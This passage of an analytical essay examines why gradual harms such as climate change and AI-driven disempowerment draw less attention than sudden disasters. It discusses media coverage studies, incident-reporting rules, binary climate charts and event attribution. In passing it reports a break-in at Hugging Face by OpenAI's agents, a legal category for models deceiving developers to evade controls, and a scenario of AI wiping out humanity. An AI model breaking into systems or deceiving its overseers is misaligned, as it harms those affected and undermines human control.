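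Fetzer and Garg found that coverage of a country rose by 7.4 per cent after an earthquake, 2.9 per cent after a technological accident such as a transport crash, 2.1 per cent after a wildfire and 1.3 per cent after a storm. They found no systematic rise for floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

Suddenness alone doesn't seem to explain the differences in coverage, because a flash flood can destroy a town in an hour, yet floods got less coverage than storms. Fetzer and Garg think that striking images make the difference. This is plausible, but they infer it from which types of disaster got more coverage and did not measure the images themselves. Death tolls may also explain some of the differences. Coverage increased substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people, and the averages for each type don't adjust for the death toll. In Eisensee and Strömberg's older data,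 the average earthquake killed 1,522 people and the average flood 170, so earthquakes may get more coverage partly because they kill more people.

The drought result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method could hardly have detected drought coverage. A drought has no real first day, so if newspapers wrote about one steadily for six months, their articles would appear both in the three days after the recorded start and in the days used for comparison, and the difference would be zero. Fetzer and Garg repeated the analysis with a window of seven days on either side, which helps with floods that forecasters see coming but not with a harm that lasts for years.

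Social ties between countries affect disaster coverage mainly by changing how much attention each death attracts. On their own, measures of connection such as trade, language and Facebook friendships explained about 0.5 per cent of the variation in coverage. The type of disaster, its death toll and its duration explained about 12 per cent, and adding the ties raised this to 19 per cent. In the researchers' model, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about as much extra attention from German media as one that kills 43 in Italy. Indian media give about as much extra attention to a storm that kills 45 people in Bangladesh as to one that kills 100 in Italy.

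So neither study isolates the effect of speed, and both suggest that a sudden harm can also go unreported if it kills few people and produces few striking images. This makes it harder to draw attention to gradual disempowerment, which has no death toll and little to photograph. Its one advantage is that it would happen in the audience's own country, where the audience's ties are strongest.

### A flood jumps the queue

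In 2022, governments agreed to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD), which helps developing countries with the effects of climate change. Its mandate covers both extreme weather and slow onset events, according to the UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, says the same of the fund's start-up phase, which offers $5 million to $20 million per project. Formally, a country losing farmland to salt has the same right to apply as one hit by a cyclone.

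When the fund first invited applications, 119 countries submitted 176 requests for a total of about $2.8 billion, FRLD (2026) reported after a July board meeting. The board put off its decisions until December because it needed more time to assess the requests. In late August, an avalanche of ice and rock set off a flood in Nepal that killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. Nepal wrote to the fund on 31 August to ask for a "special decision", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million*. On 22 October the board held an extraordinary meeting and set aside $20 million for Nepal, the first money it had earmarked for any country, CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* reported.

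In an interview for AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026), one of the fund's two chairs said, "We are not an emergency response fund." Yet the flood prompted an emergency meeting while 176 requests waited. Some of those requests presumably concerned storms and floods too, so the episode shows a preference for new disasters more than a bias against slow-onset claims.

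The flooding also influenced the loss-and-damage fund less than the headlines suggested. Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) reports how small the claim was relative to the damage. Nepal still had to submit a full proposal, and AFP reported in November that the fund had not yet paid anyone. Board members from several rich countries had warned that the decision did not change the normal procedure.

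Nobody has settled what slow-onset claims cover, which makes them harder to pursue. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that governments have no agreed definition of loss and damage and that the line between it and adaptation is fluid. The World Resources Institute (WRI), in *The Current State of Play on Financing Loss and Damage*, adds that slow-onset events make it harder to define what qualifies.

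Gradual harm is hard to fit into a claim on a loss and damage fund, as the case of a rice farmer on a sinking coast shows. Salt has crept into her fields for twenty years, and her harvest has shrunk a little in most of those years. Part of the salt comes from the rising sea and part may come from neighbours pumping out groundwater, so her government would have to estimate how much of the damage is due to climate change. It would also have to say when the loss occurred. If it applies early, the fund could reply that a sea wall or a salt-tolerant crop would solve the problem, so the money should come from adaptation funding. If it waits until the fields are useless, much of the loss will have happened before the fund existed. Even a successful claim would bring a grant for a project with an end date, while the sea would keep rising.

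Nepal could date the avalanche and count its dead and its broken bridges. It might still have had to argue about how much climate change contributed to the avalanche, but it didn't have to persuade anybody that something had happened.

### What counts as an AI incident

Institutions that monitor AI have mostly copied the accident reporting used for aircraft and medicines. Accident reporting suits an event like the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had dates, a victim and an identifiable group of systems. The ministry from the previous section is a harder test. AI systems take over a further 2 per cent of its decisions every year, and we can assume that every system works as intended and that the ministry breaks no law.

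The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The ministry could appear in it if one of its systems wrongly cut off somebody's benefits, but the yearly 2 per cent transfer of decisions would not, because no single transfer is a harmful event.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a broader definition. Since 2024, it has allowed an AI incident to be a circumstance or a series of events as well as a single event, and it includes harm to communities and violations of human rights. On a generous reading, thirty years of transfers could count as a series of events that harmed a community. But the OECD's public monitor finds incidents by searching news articles, and the AI Incident Database also relies heavily on journalism. A process that editors don't cover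 is therefore unlikely to appear in either, even if it meets the definition.

Legal duties to report do not depend on journalists. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
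- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of high-risk systems must report such an incident once they establish that it is linked, or reasonably likely to be linked, to their system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and infrastructure failures.

The ministry's conduct would most likely become reportable under the item on fundamental rights. If a system refused a woman's claim and the ministry unlawfully denied her a human review, the provider might have to report it. But the report would concern only her case, and the ministry could close the matter by giving her the review. The definition doesn't cover the combined effect of thousands of lawful decisions. Teo worries that AI can erode the human rights framework without any particular infringement, and the same concern applies to the reporting duty.

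The duty also falls on the wrong party for this purpose, because each provider knows only about its own system, while the ministry may use forty systems from a dozen companies. Every one of those companies could truthfully say that its product had caused no serious incident, and nobody would have to report on the systems' combined effect.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is narrower still. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". That last term covers only single incidents in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to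 more than a billion dollars of property damage. A gradual loss of influence therefore falls outside the definition, however large it becomes.

One category of incident in the Californian law requires no injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators can evidently require reports of a warning sign before anyone is hurt. But the sign they chose is still a single event, and gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, can happen without models deceiving anybody.

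A gradual loss of human decision-making could thus produce reports about individual cases, but probably never one about the loss itself. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, by contrast, ends in a collapse that would trigger the reporting duties, but by then a report would not be much use.

Incident reports exist so that engineers and regulators can learn quickly from a failure, and a 15-day deadline makes sense only if there is a day to count from. Broadening the definition of an incident to include slow social change would swamp the authorities with claims they could neither verify nor close. Unemployment is a better comparison because it also has no first day. Governments track it by surveying households rather than waiting for employers to report it as an incident. Statisticians publish the figure on a fixed date, and journalists cover the release as an event.

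AI oversight already has a few instruments of this kind. The Californian law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Sharma and colleagues found the rise in potentially disempowering conversations in 2025 by rating conversations spanning more than a year, and no incident report would have revealed it. But no law yet requires a ministry to publish the share of its decisions that people still make.

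## Showing a gradual trend as thresholds and yes-or-no data

A monthly figure gives journalists something to report, but few readers will care if it moves by only a fraction of a per cent each time. One remedy is to report something that either happened or did not, such as whether a lake froze hard enough for skating. Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to do so, but winters there have warmed by about 4 °F since 1970 and the ice is now rarely thick enough, according to the environmental news site Grist. In 2020 Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton University, interviewed long-standing residents, who had noticed that they skated less but had not necessarily linked this to climate change. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the research team's own account, describes how these interviews led the team to ask whether reporting on lake ice could get the attention of people who had stopped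 noticing the temperature.

### The lake in Townsville

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told American volunteers about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skate. Each volunteer then saw one chart covering 1939 to 2019. For 379 of them, the chart showed each winter's average temperature. For the other 387, it was binary, showing only whether the lake had frozen completely each winter.

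To make the comparison fair, the researchers built the charts in 18 pairs. For each lake chart they let the probability of freezing fall in a straight line, passing through 50 per cent halfway, and drew a yes or a no for each winter. They then constructed a temperature series with exactly the same correlation with time. (A correlation of 0 means no trend, and 1 means that every point lies on a straight line. These ran from 0.1 to 0.7.)

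On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake chart rated the effect of climate change on Townsville at 7.5 on average, and people who saw the temperature chart rated it at 6.6. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although only the other group had seen any temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, puts the main effect at *d* = 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), which means the gap is 0.4 times the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone from the lake group would give a higher rating than someone from the temperature group about 61 times in 100. The effect is moderate, but large for a change as simple as swapping one chart for another.

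The researchers ran the test with another 301 people and drew a trend line through the temperatures, in case the first temperature group had missed the trend among the scattered dots. The lake chart still got higher ratings. A plain repeat with 440 people gave the same result.

Liu and colleagues then tried real data from five lakes that freeze in some winters and not in others, and told people where each lake was and what visitors did there. Among 235 participants, the ratings were 7.76 for ice and 6.71 for temperature. Using real data brings the test closer to ordinary use, but the researchers had picked the five lakes with the strongest trends in freezing, so a campaigner's chart of a local lake might be less dramatic.

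### Seeing a jump in a slope

Liu and colleagues suspected that the lake charts worked partly because people saw a changepoint in them, an abrupt shift in the pattern. None of the simulated series contained one, since the probability of freezing fell at the same rate throughout. In a second experiment with 392 people, 73 per cent of those who saw a lake chart reported a changepoint, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year.

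The wording may partly explain the high figure for temperatures. The question defined a changepoint as a point with a pronounced deviation from the typical pattern, and a single very cold winter would fit that definition.

To explain the difference, the researchers wrote down how an ideal statistician would look for a changepoint. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the change came after winter *i* is

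P(change at *i* | data) ∝ P(change at *i*) × P(winters up to *i* | θ₁) × P(winters after *i* | θ₂)

The first term on the right is the prior, the probability of a change at *i* before seeing the data. They give every year the same prior. The other two terms are the likelihoods of the earlier and later winters. For a lake, θ₁ is the chance of freezing in a given winter before the change, and θ₂ is the chance after it.

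Take ten winters, with 1 for a frozen lake and 0 for open water:

1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0

The lake froze in five winters out of ten. If the chance of freezing was 50 per cent throughout, the likelihood of this exact series is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098. Now suppose that the chance changed after the fourth winter. The lake froze in all four winters before the split and in one of the six after it, so the best-fitting rates are 1 and 1/6. The likelihood is then

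1⁴ × (1/6) × (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.067

That is 69 times as high. The same calculation for every possible split, with equal priors, gives the following.

| Split after winter | Likelihood | Probability of this split, if there was one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 0.0021 each | 1% each |
| 2 or 8 | 0.0050 each | 3% each |
| 3 or 7 | 0.0152 each | 8% each |
| 4 or 6 | 0.0670 each | 36% each |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 4% |

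Nearly three quarters of the probability falls on two of the nine possible splits, so the series looks as if something happened in the middle.

The factor of 69 greatly overstates the evidence for a sudden change. Two rates chosen to fit the data always fit at least as well as one, because they could be equal, and they nearly always fit better. Even ten tosses of a fair coin would seem to contain a split. A fairer test averages over all possible rates instead of picking the best ones. On that test, the data are 13 times as probable under a split after winter four as under a constant rate, and only about 5 times as probable under a split at an unknown place.

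Another problem is that the split is compared with a constant rate, when it should be compared with a gradual decline. Suppose that the chance of freezing fell in equal steps from 95 per cent in the first winter to 5 per cent in the last. The likelihood of the series would then be 0.031, nearly half that of the best split, even though this line was not fitted to the data. Ten winters are too few to distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden change.

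The formula assumes that there was exactly one changepoint and estimates only when it occurred, so it never compares a sudden change with a steady decline. Liu and colleagues' claim that even an optimal model is prone to the illusion should therefore be read narrowly. They ran the model on 30 pairs of simulated series, and it concentrated its probability on fewer years in the lake data than in the temperature data. This means that a perfect reasoner who already believed in a single sudden change would date it more confidently from a lake chart. If the same reasoner also considered a steady decline, they might well prefer that explanation.

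The model can fit temperatures more loosely because it describes a run of winters with both an average and a variance, which measures how far single winters usually stray from the average. If single winters vary a lot, a slow drift looks like ordinary variation. In the model, a winter that is *x* degrees from the average multiplies the likelihood by exp(−*x*² ÷ 2σ²), where σ² is the variance. The simulated temperatures had a variance of about 2.6, so ten winters that are each one degree off would cut the likelihood to 15 per cent of what a perfect fit would give, which is easy to put down to chance. With a variance of 1, the same ten winters would cut it to 0.7 per cent. When the researchers set the variance to 1, the model picked out changepoints in the temperatures much more sharply.

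In a yes-or-no series, the probability of a yes also determines the scatter, so there is no separate variance to hide a gradual trend. Four frozen winters in a row suggest that the probability of freezing is close to 1, which makes even one winter of open water surprising.

### A true chart and a false belief

Using a chart that works by making people see a jump that isn't there looks like a trick. Rachit Dubey, a co-author of the study, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people," because both groups saw the same trend in different formats. More exactly, according to the published abstract, the study compares different datasets with equivalent trends.

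The two charts may not have been equivalent. Lakes freeze when it gets cold enough, so a freezing record is roughly a temperature record reduced to two categories, which discards information. If temperatures follow a bell curve and the freezing threshold falls near the middle, the correlation with time drops by about a fifth. A lake chart with a correlation of 0.47 would therefore normally belong to a town whose temperatures have a correlation of about 0.59. The researchers gave both charts a correlation of 0.47, which paired the lake with a weaker warming trend than the one that would have melted it. The experiment with real lakes avoids this problem, but those lakes were hand-picked. The binary display therefore probably has a real advantage, but its size is uncertain.

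The illusion may also matter less than its prominence in the paper suggests. In the second experiment, people who saw a changepoint rated the climate impact higher with either chart (7.95 against 6.95 for the lake, and 7.21 against 6.53 for temperature). The average gap between the two charts was about 0.8 points. If the temperature group had reported changepoints as often as the lake group did, its average would have risen by only about 0.1. A similar calculation for the lake group gives about 0.2, so most of the gap remains either way. This estimate is rough, since a jump on a lake chart may be more vivid than one on a temperature chart, but it suggests that the lake chart would still have much of its effect on people who did not see a changepoint.

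To explain the rest of the effect, Liu and colleagues mention that yes-or-no charts take less effort to read and that people may mind losing their skating. They tested the second idea on 200 people by relabelling the same lake data as winters above or below 29 °F. The temperature labels weakened the effect when the trend was faint but made little difference when it was clear.

The dots are accurate, as Dubey says, but critics could fairly object that many viewers come away with a false belief about them. How much this matters depends on what viewers use the belief for. Someone who thinks Townsville's winters changed abruptly in 1975 is wrong about the timing but right that they changed. If she looks for the cause, though, she may blame something unrelated that happened that year, such as the opening of a power station. A binary display can therefore help people notice a slow harm while making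 its cause harder to find. A caption giving the number of frozen winters in each decade would correct the impression of a sudden change while keeping the yes-or-no freeze data.

The best-known chart of this kind is probably the warming stripes, designed by the climate scientist Ed Hawkins as a row of coloured bars, one for each year. According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, blue bars mark years cooler than the 1961 to 2010 average and red bars mark warmer ones. Dubey thinks his study explains the stripes' popularity, and says in NOMIS Foundation's *How to break through climate apathy* that they present continuous data "in a more binary format". They are only partly binary, because the shade of each bar also shows how far that year was from the average. The experiments did not include the stripes, so his explanation is a guess, but combining two colours with many shades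 may be a good compromise.

Jennifer Marlon of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication told Grist that binary visuals could convey urgency but tend to lose complexity and richness. They lose the most far from the threshold. If a lake freezes at an average winter temperature of −1 °C, a yes-or-no chart of whether it froze looks the same after warming from −8 to −4 °C, or from 2 to 6 °C. The chart changes only when temperatures are near the threshold, and once the lake has stopped freezing for good, every new entry is "no". Liu and colleagues leave to future research whether people would get used to a long run of "no", as they get used to warmer winters. They also leave open whether such charts lead to action such as voting, which is very different from rating how badly a fictional town has fared.

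### The 1.5 °C limit

Physics sets the threshold for freezing, but governments can also set thresholds by agreement. In Paris in 2015, they agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. A limit like this turns a gradual rise in temperature into a yes-or-no question of whether governments have kept their commitment.

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, accept that political temperature targets are useful milestones, but object that people mistake them for physical tipping points. They cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which even participants in the international climate negotiations commonly made this mistake. According to Kopp and colleagues, governments chose 1.5 and 2 °C mainly because of evidence of economic harm and concern for vulnerable people, and no particular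 increment of warming separates today's already dangerous climate from a catastrophic one.

Believing that 1.5 °C of warming will bring sudden catastrophe can do harm both before and after the world reaches it. Beforehand, people might use the belief to justify drastic emergency measures, such as spraying particles into the stratosphere to keep warming at 1.49 °C. Afterwards, it encourages people to give up. If no catastrophe promptly follows, scientists may also seem to have raised a false alarm. Kopp and colleagues cite research on false alarms in weather forecasting for this last point, but they present the loss of trust in climate science as a hypothesis for others to test.

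In 2024 the global average temperature exceeded the pre-industrial level by more than 1.5 °C for the first time in a calendar year. That does not by itself breach the Paris limit, which scientists judge by a long-term average, but a campaigner who has spent years calling 1.5 °C the point of no return now has to explain the difference. Ritchie (2025) argues that the climate can pass a critical level of warming briefly without tipping, so cutting the time spent above 1.5 °C would considerably reduce the risk. This is harder to convey in a slogan than a limit that must never be crossed.

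Deadlines have the same weakness. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that keeping warming to 1.5 °C would require global emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030. Headline writers and campaigners turned this into a warning that the world had twelve years left. The IPCC's date marked a stage on a path of falling emissions, and missing it by a year would mean a little more warming. But anyone who took the slogan literally will have to say in 2031 either that it is too late or that there is a new deadline.

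### The dispute over tipping points

The IPCC defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Kopp and colleagues count more than 2,200 papers on climate tipping points. The climate scientists who adopted the term in the 2000s wanted to convey urgency as well as describe physics. Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) recall in *Missing the (tipping) point* that early advocates feared smooth projections would lull society into "a false sense of security".

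Kopp and colleagues object that the label "tipping point" covers things with little in common. The loss of an ice sheet reinforces itself and cannot be undone, but it can take many centuries. Arctic summer sea ice, the first tipping point climate scientists proposed, seems to shrink in proportion to the warming and could recover. A review put the threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation that carries heat northwards between 1.4 and 8 °C. In some climate models, this circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions, so there is no single threshold to find.

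They also doubt that the term moves people to act. Democracies tend to change policy after a crisis that everyone recognises. A heatwave or a flood can be such a crisis, but a tipping point may pass without anyone knowing until long afterwards. In a British survey they cite, people were less aware of tipping points than of climate change in general, and more doubtful that society could respond to them effectively.

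Two experiments suggest that tipping-point language makes less difference than either side expects. Nadeau and colleagues surveyed 851 Norwegians in late 2022 and found that only 13 per cent could give a correct example or feature of a climate tipping point. Half then spent two to three minutes reading a text about tipping points, while the other half read one of similar length about climate change in general. The tipping-point text raised concern only very slightly more. An earlier experiment, reported by Kopp and colleagues, compared a forecast of steady warming with one that accelerated past tipping points. It found no significant difference in how controllable or catastrophic people thought climate change was, or in their beliefs about whether action would help. The warnings of sudden change did not frighten these readers much or make them give up.

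Two differences may help explain why a chart of lake ice works when a text about tipping points has little effect. The chart shows ice loss that has already happened, whereas the text describes an unfamiliar process that may happen at an unknown date. The studies also asked different questions. Liu and colleagues asked people to judge the data in front of them, while Nadeau and colleagues asked how concerned they were about climate change, on which most adults already have an opinion. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from measuring two different things, and the lake chart might do no better than the text if its viewers answered the Norwegian questionnaire.

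Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, agree that loose usage of the term "tipping point" is causing confusion, but they propose a stricter definition rather than dropping it. They call a change a tipping event only if the system stops responding in proportion to whatever is pushing it and then settles into a lasting new pattern. Researchers must also be able to attribute the departure from a proportional response to a self-amplifying process. They warn that people often label a changepoint in a data series as the tipping point, although it generally does not show where a critical threshold lies. The lake charts can be even more misleading, because the changepoint people see in them may not be in the data.

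This definition would help writers on AI, who also often warn of points of no return, to make such claims more carefully. The loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe between automation and shrinking human skills could amplify itself, but calling it a tipping event would require evidence that people's influence was falling faster than the spread of AI alone could explain. Nobody can show that without a measure of influence.

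### A yes-or-no chart for AI

Anthropic has published some of the closest equivalents to a temperature record for automation. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, the company reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it used its own models to rate who led the work.

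A curve that climbs from 1 to 26 per cent in six months already looks dramatic, and turning it into a binary display would mostly destroy information. If the chart shows only whether Claude writes more than half of the code, the answer changes once, from no to yes, and the months before and after look flat. A threshold of 20 or 80 per cent would put the change in a different month. Data on whether a lake froze don't have this problem, because the person drawing the chart can't choose the temperature at which water freezes.

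The figures also measure work, and people can hand over work without losing control of it. A programmer who reads every line Claude writes and rejects the bad ones still decides what the company ships.

A measure closer to influence would record whether a person reviewed a decision. For example, the ministry that hands AI systems a further 2 per cent of its decisions each year could be required to publish, for every refused disability benefit, whether an official read the file and could have changed the outcome before the letter went out. Each refusal would get a yes or a no, and a claimant who received a no would immediately understand what it meant. A chart of these answers would be as simple as the ice record, and it would show something that ought to matter to people in a way that a 2 per cent increase does not.

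But the record would hide a lot. An official who handles 16 files in an eight-hour day has half an hour for each. If the ministry gives her 400, she has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve whatever the system recommends, but the record would still show "yes" every time. It would also leave out claims that the software discouraged people from making, and the choices about rules and thresholds that settled most cases before any file existed. And it wouldn't show whether the ministry had lost all reason to fear the claimants' anger, which is the loss that Kulveit and colleagues care about most.

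Combining the decisions into one monthly yes-or-no answer creates another problem. If the ministry reports whether people reviewed *every* refusal, one mislaid file turns the answer to no. If it reports whether they reviewed *any*, the answer stays yes even when 99 per cent of refusals go out unread. Unlike a lake, the ministry has an incentive to influence the record. It would have good reason to prefer the second version, and once officials know that the public is watching the box, they will make sure that somebody ticks it.

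One way to address this problem is to record an outcome instead of a procedure. An auditor could slip a few files with known errors into the pile each month and publish whether the reviewers caught them. A reviewer with 72 seconds would start to miss some. The result would alternate between yes and no for a while, just as a lake in its last decades of ice freezes in some winters and not others. The test would also reveal a decline that the reviewers might not notice, like that of the Polish endoscopists. It would still measure only the quality of review, and someone would have to choose how obvious the planted errors should be.

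Liu and colleagues tested only climate data, so it is unknown whether such a chart would affect people as the lake data did. One reason for doubt is that, in their relabelling experiment, labels naming something people might miss helped when the trend was faint. Few people enjoy having a benefit claim reviewed as they might enjoy skating, and some would welcome a faster answer from a machine. A communicator might do better to chart something claimants already value, such as whether they can speak by phone to someone with the power to reverse a refusal.

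### When the date moves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. The scenario describes, almost month by month, how AI systems overtake the best human programmers in March 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In the worse of its two endings, they wipe out humanity in 2030. The title and dates made the scenario much easier to discuss than a warning about "the coming decades", and many people who don't usually follow AI forecasts read it.

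When the forecasters published the scenario, their central estimates were already somewhat later than 2027. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. This was a routine update for the forecasters, but a newspaper reader could easily see it as a postponed doomsday prophecy, more than a year before the scenario's first big date.

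The date in a forecast tends to move later even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose she gives a 30 per cent chance that an event will happen by the end of 2027, and a 50 per cent chance that it will happen by the end of 2030. If it has not happened by the start of 2028, that hardly refutes her, because she thought this the likelier result. But only 20 of the remaining 70 percentage points fall before the end of 2030, so the chance of the event by then is now 20 ÷ 70, or 29 per cent. The date by which she thinks the event as likely as not has moved beyond 2030, although she has learned only that it did not happen by the end of 2027. Fresh evidence could move the date earlier again, but her audience will remember only "2027" and conclude that she was wrong.

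A date would suit gradual disempowerment even less. *AI 2027* describes events that observers could recognise, so it can turn out right or wrong. If somebody predicted that people would lose control of their institutions in 2035, there would be no agreed way to tell whether they had. Critics could call the prediction a false alarm, and believers could say the loss had already happened.

A limit like 1.5 °C avoids this because it is a commitment rather than a prediction of when disaster will strike. A parliament could decide, for instance, that no more than 10% of benefit refusals may go out before an official has reviewed the case. The number would be arbitrary, and its defenders would have to admit that 9% is better and that 11% would not end democracy. Kopp and colleagues say that anyone who wants to govern by tipping points must specify what people would do if, and only if, they knew that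 one was about to be crossed. For most climate tipping points, nobody has a good answer beyond cutting emissions faster. But if unreviewed refusals approached the 10% limit, the ministry could stop automating refusals until it had hired more reviewers.

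## Linking single events to a slow cause

A slow process can also get into the news when someone shows how much it contributed to an event that journalists are already covering. Climate scientists do this with event attribution, which estimates how much a long-running cause changed the probability or severity of one event.

### The world with and without the cause

Suppose that a town has a severe heatwave. Scientists estimate the probability of a heatwave at least as severe in any one year of today's climate, which they call p₁. They then estimate the same probability for a climate without human emissions, which they call p₀. The World Weather Attribution group, whose method Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, set out, reports the result as a probability ratio. Other researchers report an attributable fraction, which contains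 the same information:

probability ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

attributable fraction = 1 − p₀ ÷ p₁

If p₀ is 0.01 and p₁ is 0.05, the ratio is 5 and the fraction is 0.8. In a thousand years of each climate, we would expect about 50 such heatwaves with the emissions and 10 without them, so the emissions account for 40 of the 50.

Nobody can tell which 40 of the 50 heatwaves would not have happened without the emissions. But *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) shows that, on two assumptions, 0.8 is also the probability that a particular one of these heatwaves would not have happened without the emissions. The first is that the cause comes from outside the system, so that nothing else drives both the cause and the event. The second is that the cause never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened. If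 only the first assumption holds, 0.8 is a lower bound on that probability.

A small shift in temperature can make a rare extreme several times as likely. The fraction therefore does not mean that emissions supplied 80 per cent of the heat. Without them, the same week might have been only a degree or two cooler.

An attributable fraction also measures only whether the cause was necessary. Hannart and colleagues give a second formula for whether it was sufficient, meaning the probability that adding the emissions would have produced a heatwave in a year that had neither:

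probability of sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)

With the same numbers, this is 1 − 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.04. The emissions were probably necessary for the heatwave but nowhere near enough to cause it, because it also required particular weather conditions. Hannart and colleagues compare this to a man who fires a gun in a seemingly empty public place and hits somebody a kilometre away. The shot was very unlikely to hit anyone, but a court would still blame him, because the victim would have been unharmed if he had not fired. In a civil case, the court asks whether the victim would more likely than not have been unharmed without the defendant's act, which corresponds to a fraction above 0.5 or a probability ratio above 2.

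One study of the 2003 European heatwave treats a summer that hot as a 1-in-1,250-year event without emissions and a 1-in-125-year event with them. The probability of necessity is then 0.9 and the probability of sufficiency is 0.007. Both return periods were chosen from wide, overlapping ranges, so these figures are only illustrative. If the question is instead whether at least one such summer would occur in 200 years, both probabilities are about 0.8. That calculation unrealistically assumes a constant climate for two centuries, but it shows why a slow cause may look weak when people judge it over one year and strong over a long period.

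### Models and records

Scientists cannot observe p₀, because there is no second Earth without the emissions. Instead, they run climate models with and without the greenhouse gases and compare how often the event occurs, or they use the late-nineteenth-century climate to approximate one without the emissions. According to Hannart and colleagues, the computing required typically limits researchers to between 10 and 100 runs. That is too few to measure the frequency of a once-in-a-thousand-years event by counting, so they have to assume a shape for the distribution of extremes and use it to estimate the probability of the rarest ones.

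Researchers must check the models against records. Philip and colleagues would ideally have 150 years of consistent observations, but these rarely exist. Weather stations move, instruments change, and one station's log shows 660 millimetres of rain in a day because somebody misplaced a decimal point. The group cannot do a study without reliable observations of the event or of earlier ones like it, and it also needs models that can reproduce that kind of extreme.

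Even a clear trend in good records may have causes other than global warming. Philip and colleagues cite research on heat in India, where air pollution and irrigation matter as much as global warming, and on European winter storms, where land-surface roughness appears to matter much more than warming does.

Attribution studies usually link the weather to climate change, rather than the deaths it causes, because a society's defences can change faster than its climate. After 2003, Paris and Barcelona introduced heat plans, and deaths from high temperatures there more than halved. A researcher who looked only at deaths might have concluded that the heat was becoming less dangerous.

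Event attribution also shares some of the news media's bias. Researchers who wait for media requests will mostly study sudden disasters in places that already get attention. Because they start from events that have happened, they seldom study the kinds of extreme weather that climate change has made rarer.

### Whether events change minds

There is only weak evidence that people will demand action once they have lived through the weather that scientists warned about, as many campaigners hope. In *A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change*, Xia, Ye and colleagues (2022) combined 302 results from 70 articles and found a correlation of 0.098 between experiencing such weather and people's views on climate change, which means that experience accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in views. Simpler statistical models gave lower correlations,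 between 0.05 and 0.07. The correlation was higher in studies that asked people what weather they had experienced, perhaps because people who already worry about the climate are more likely to notice and report unusual weather. Xia and colleagues also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing what to count as extreme weather. Quoß and Rudolph (2026), in *How to Prove Anything with the Weather*, counted at least 280 plausible measures in the literature and tried 34 of them on the same data. They interviewed almost 3,000 Swiss residents in early 2018 and again in late 2019, with two record-breaking summers in between, and matched each person's address to daily weather data. Extreme weather slightly increased support for stricter climate policy under two of the 34 measures, reduced it under one, and had no significant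 effect under the other 31. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 34 independent tests, so three is little more than chance would produce.

The Swiss data also suggest that the process fails when people don't notice extreme weather. People who lived where the weather was more extreme did not perceive their weather as more extreme than people elsewhere perceived theirs, so they had no new experience to connect with climate change.

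Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, separate exposure to extreme weather from people's beliefs about its cause. They surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries about five policies, ranging from protecting forests (82 per cent supported this "very much") to taxing carbon-intensive foods such as beef (22 per cent). They also modelled the share of each country's population that faced each of seven kinds of extreme weather in an average year over the past few decades.

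For five of the seven kinds of event, a country's exposure did not predict how strongly its people supported the policies. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and lower in those with more heavy rain, but both relationships disappeared after controlling for land area and national levels of belief in climate change. Stronger subjective attribution, the belief that climate change had made such events worse, did predict stronger support.

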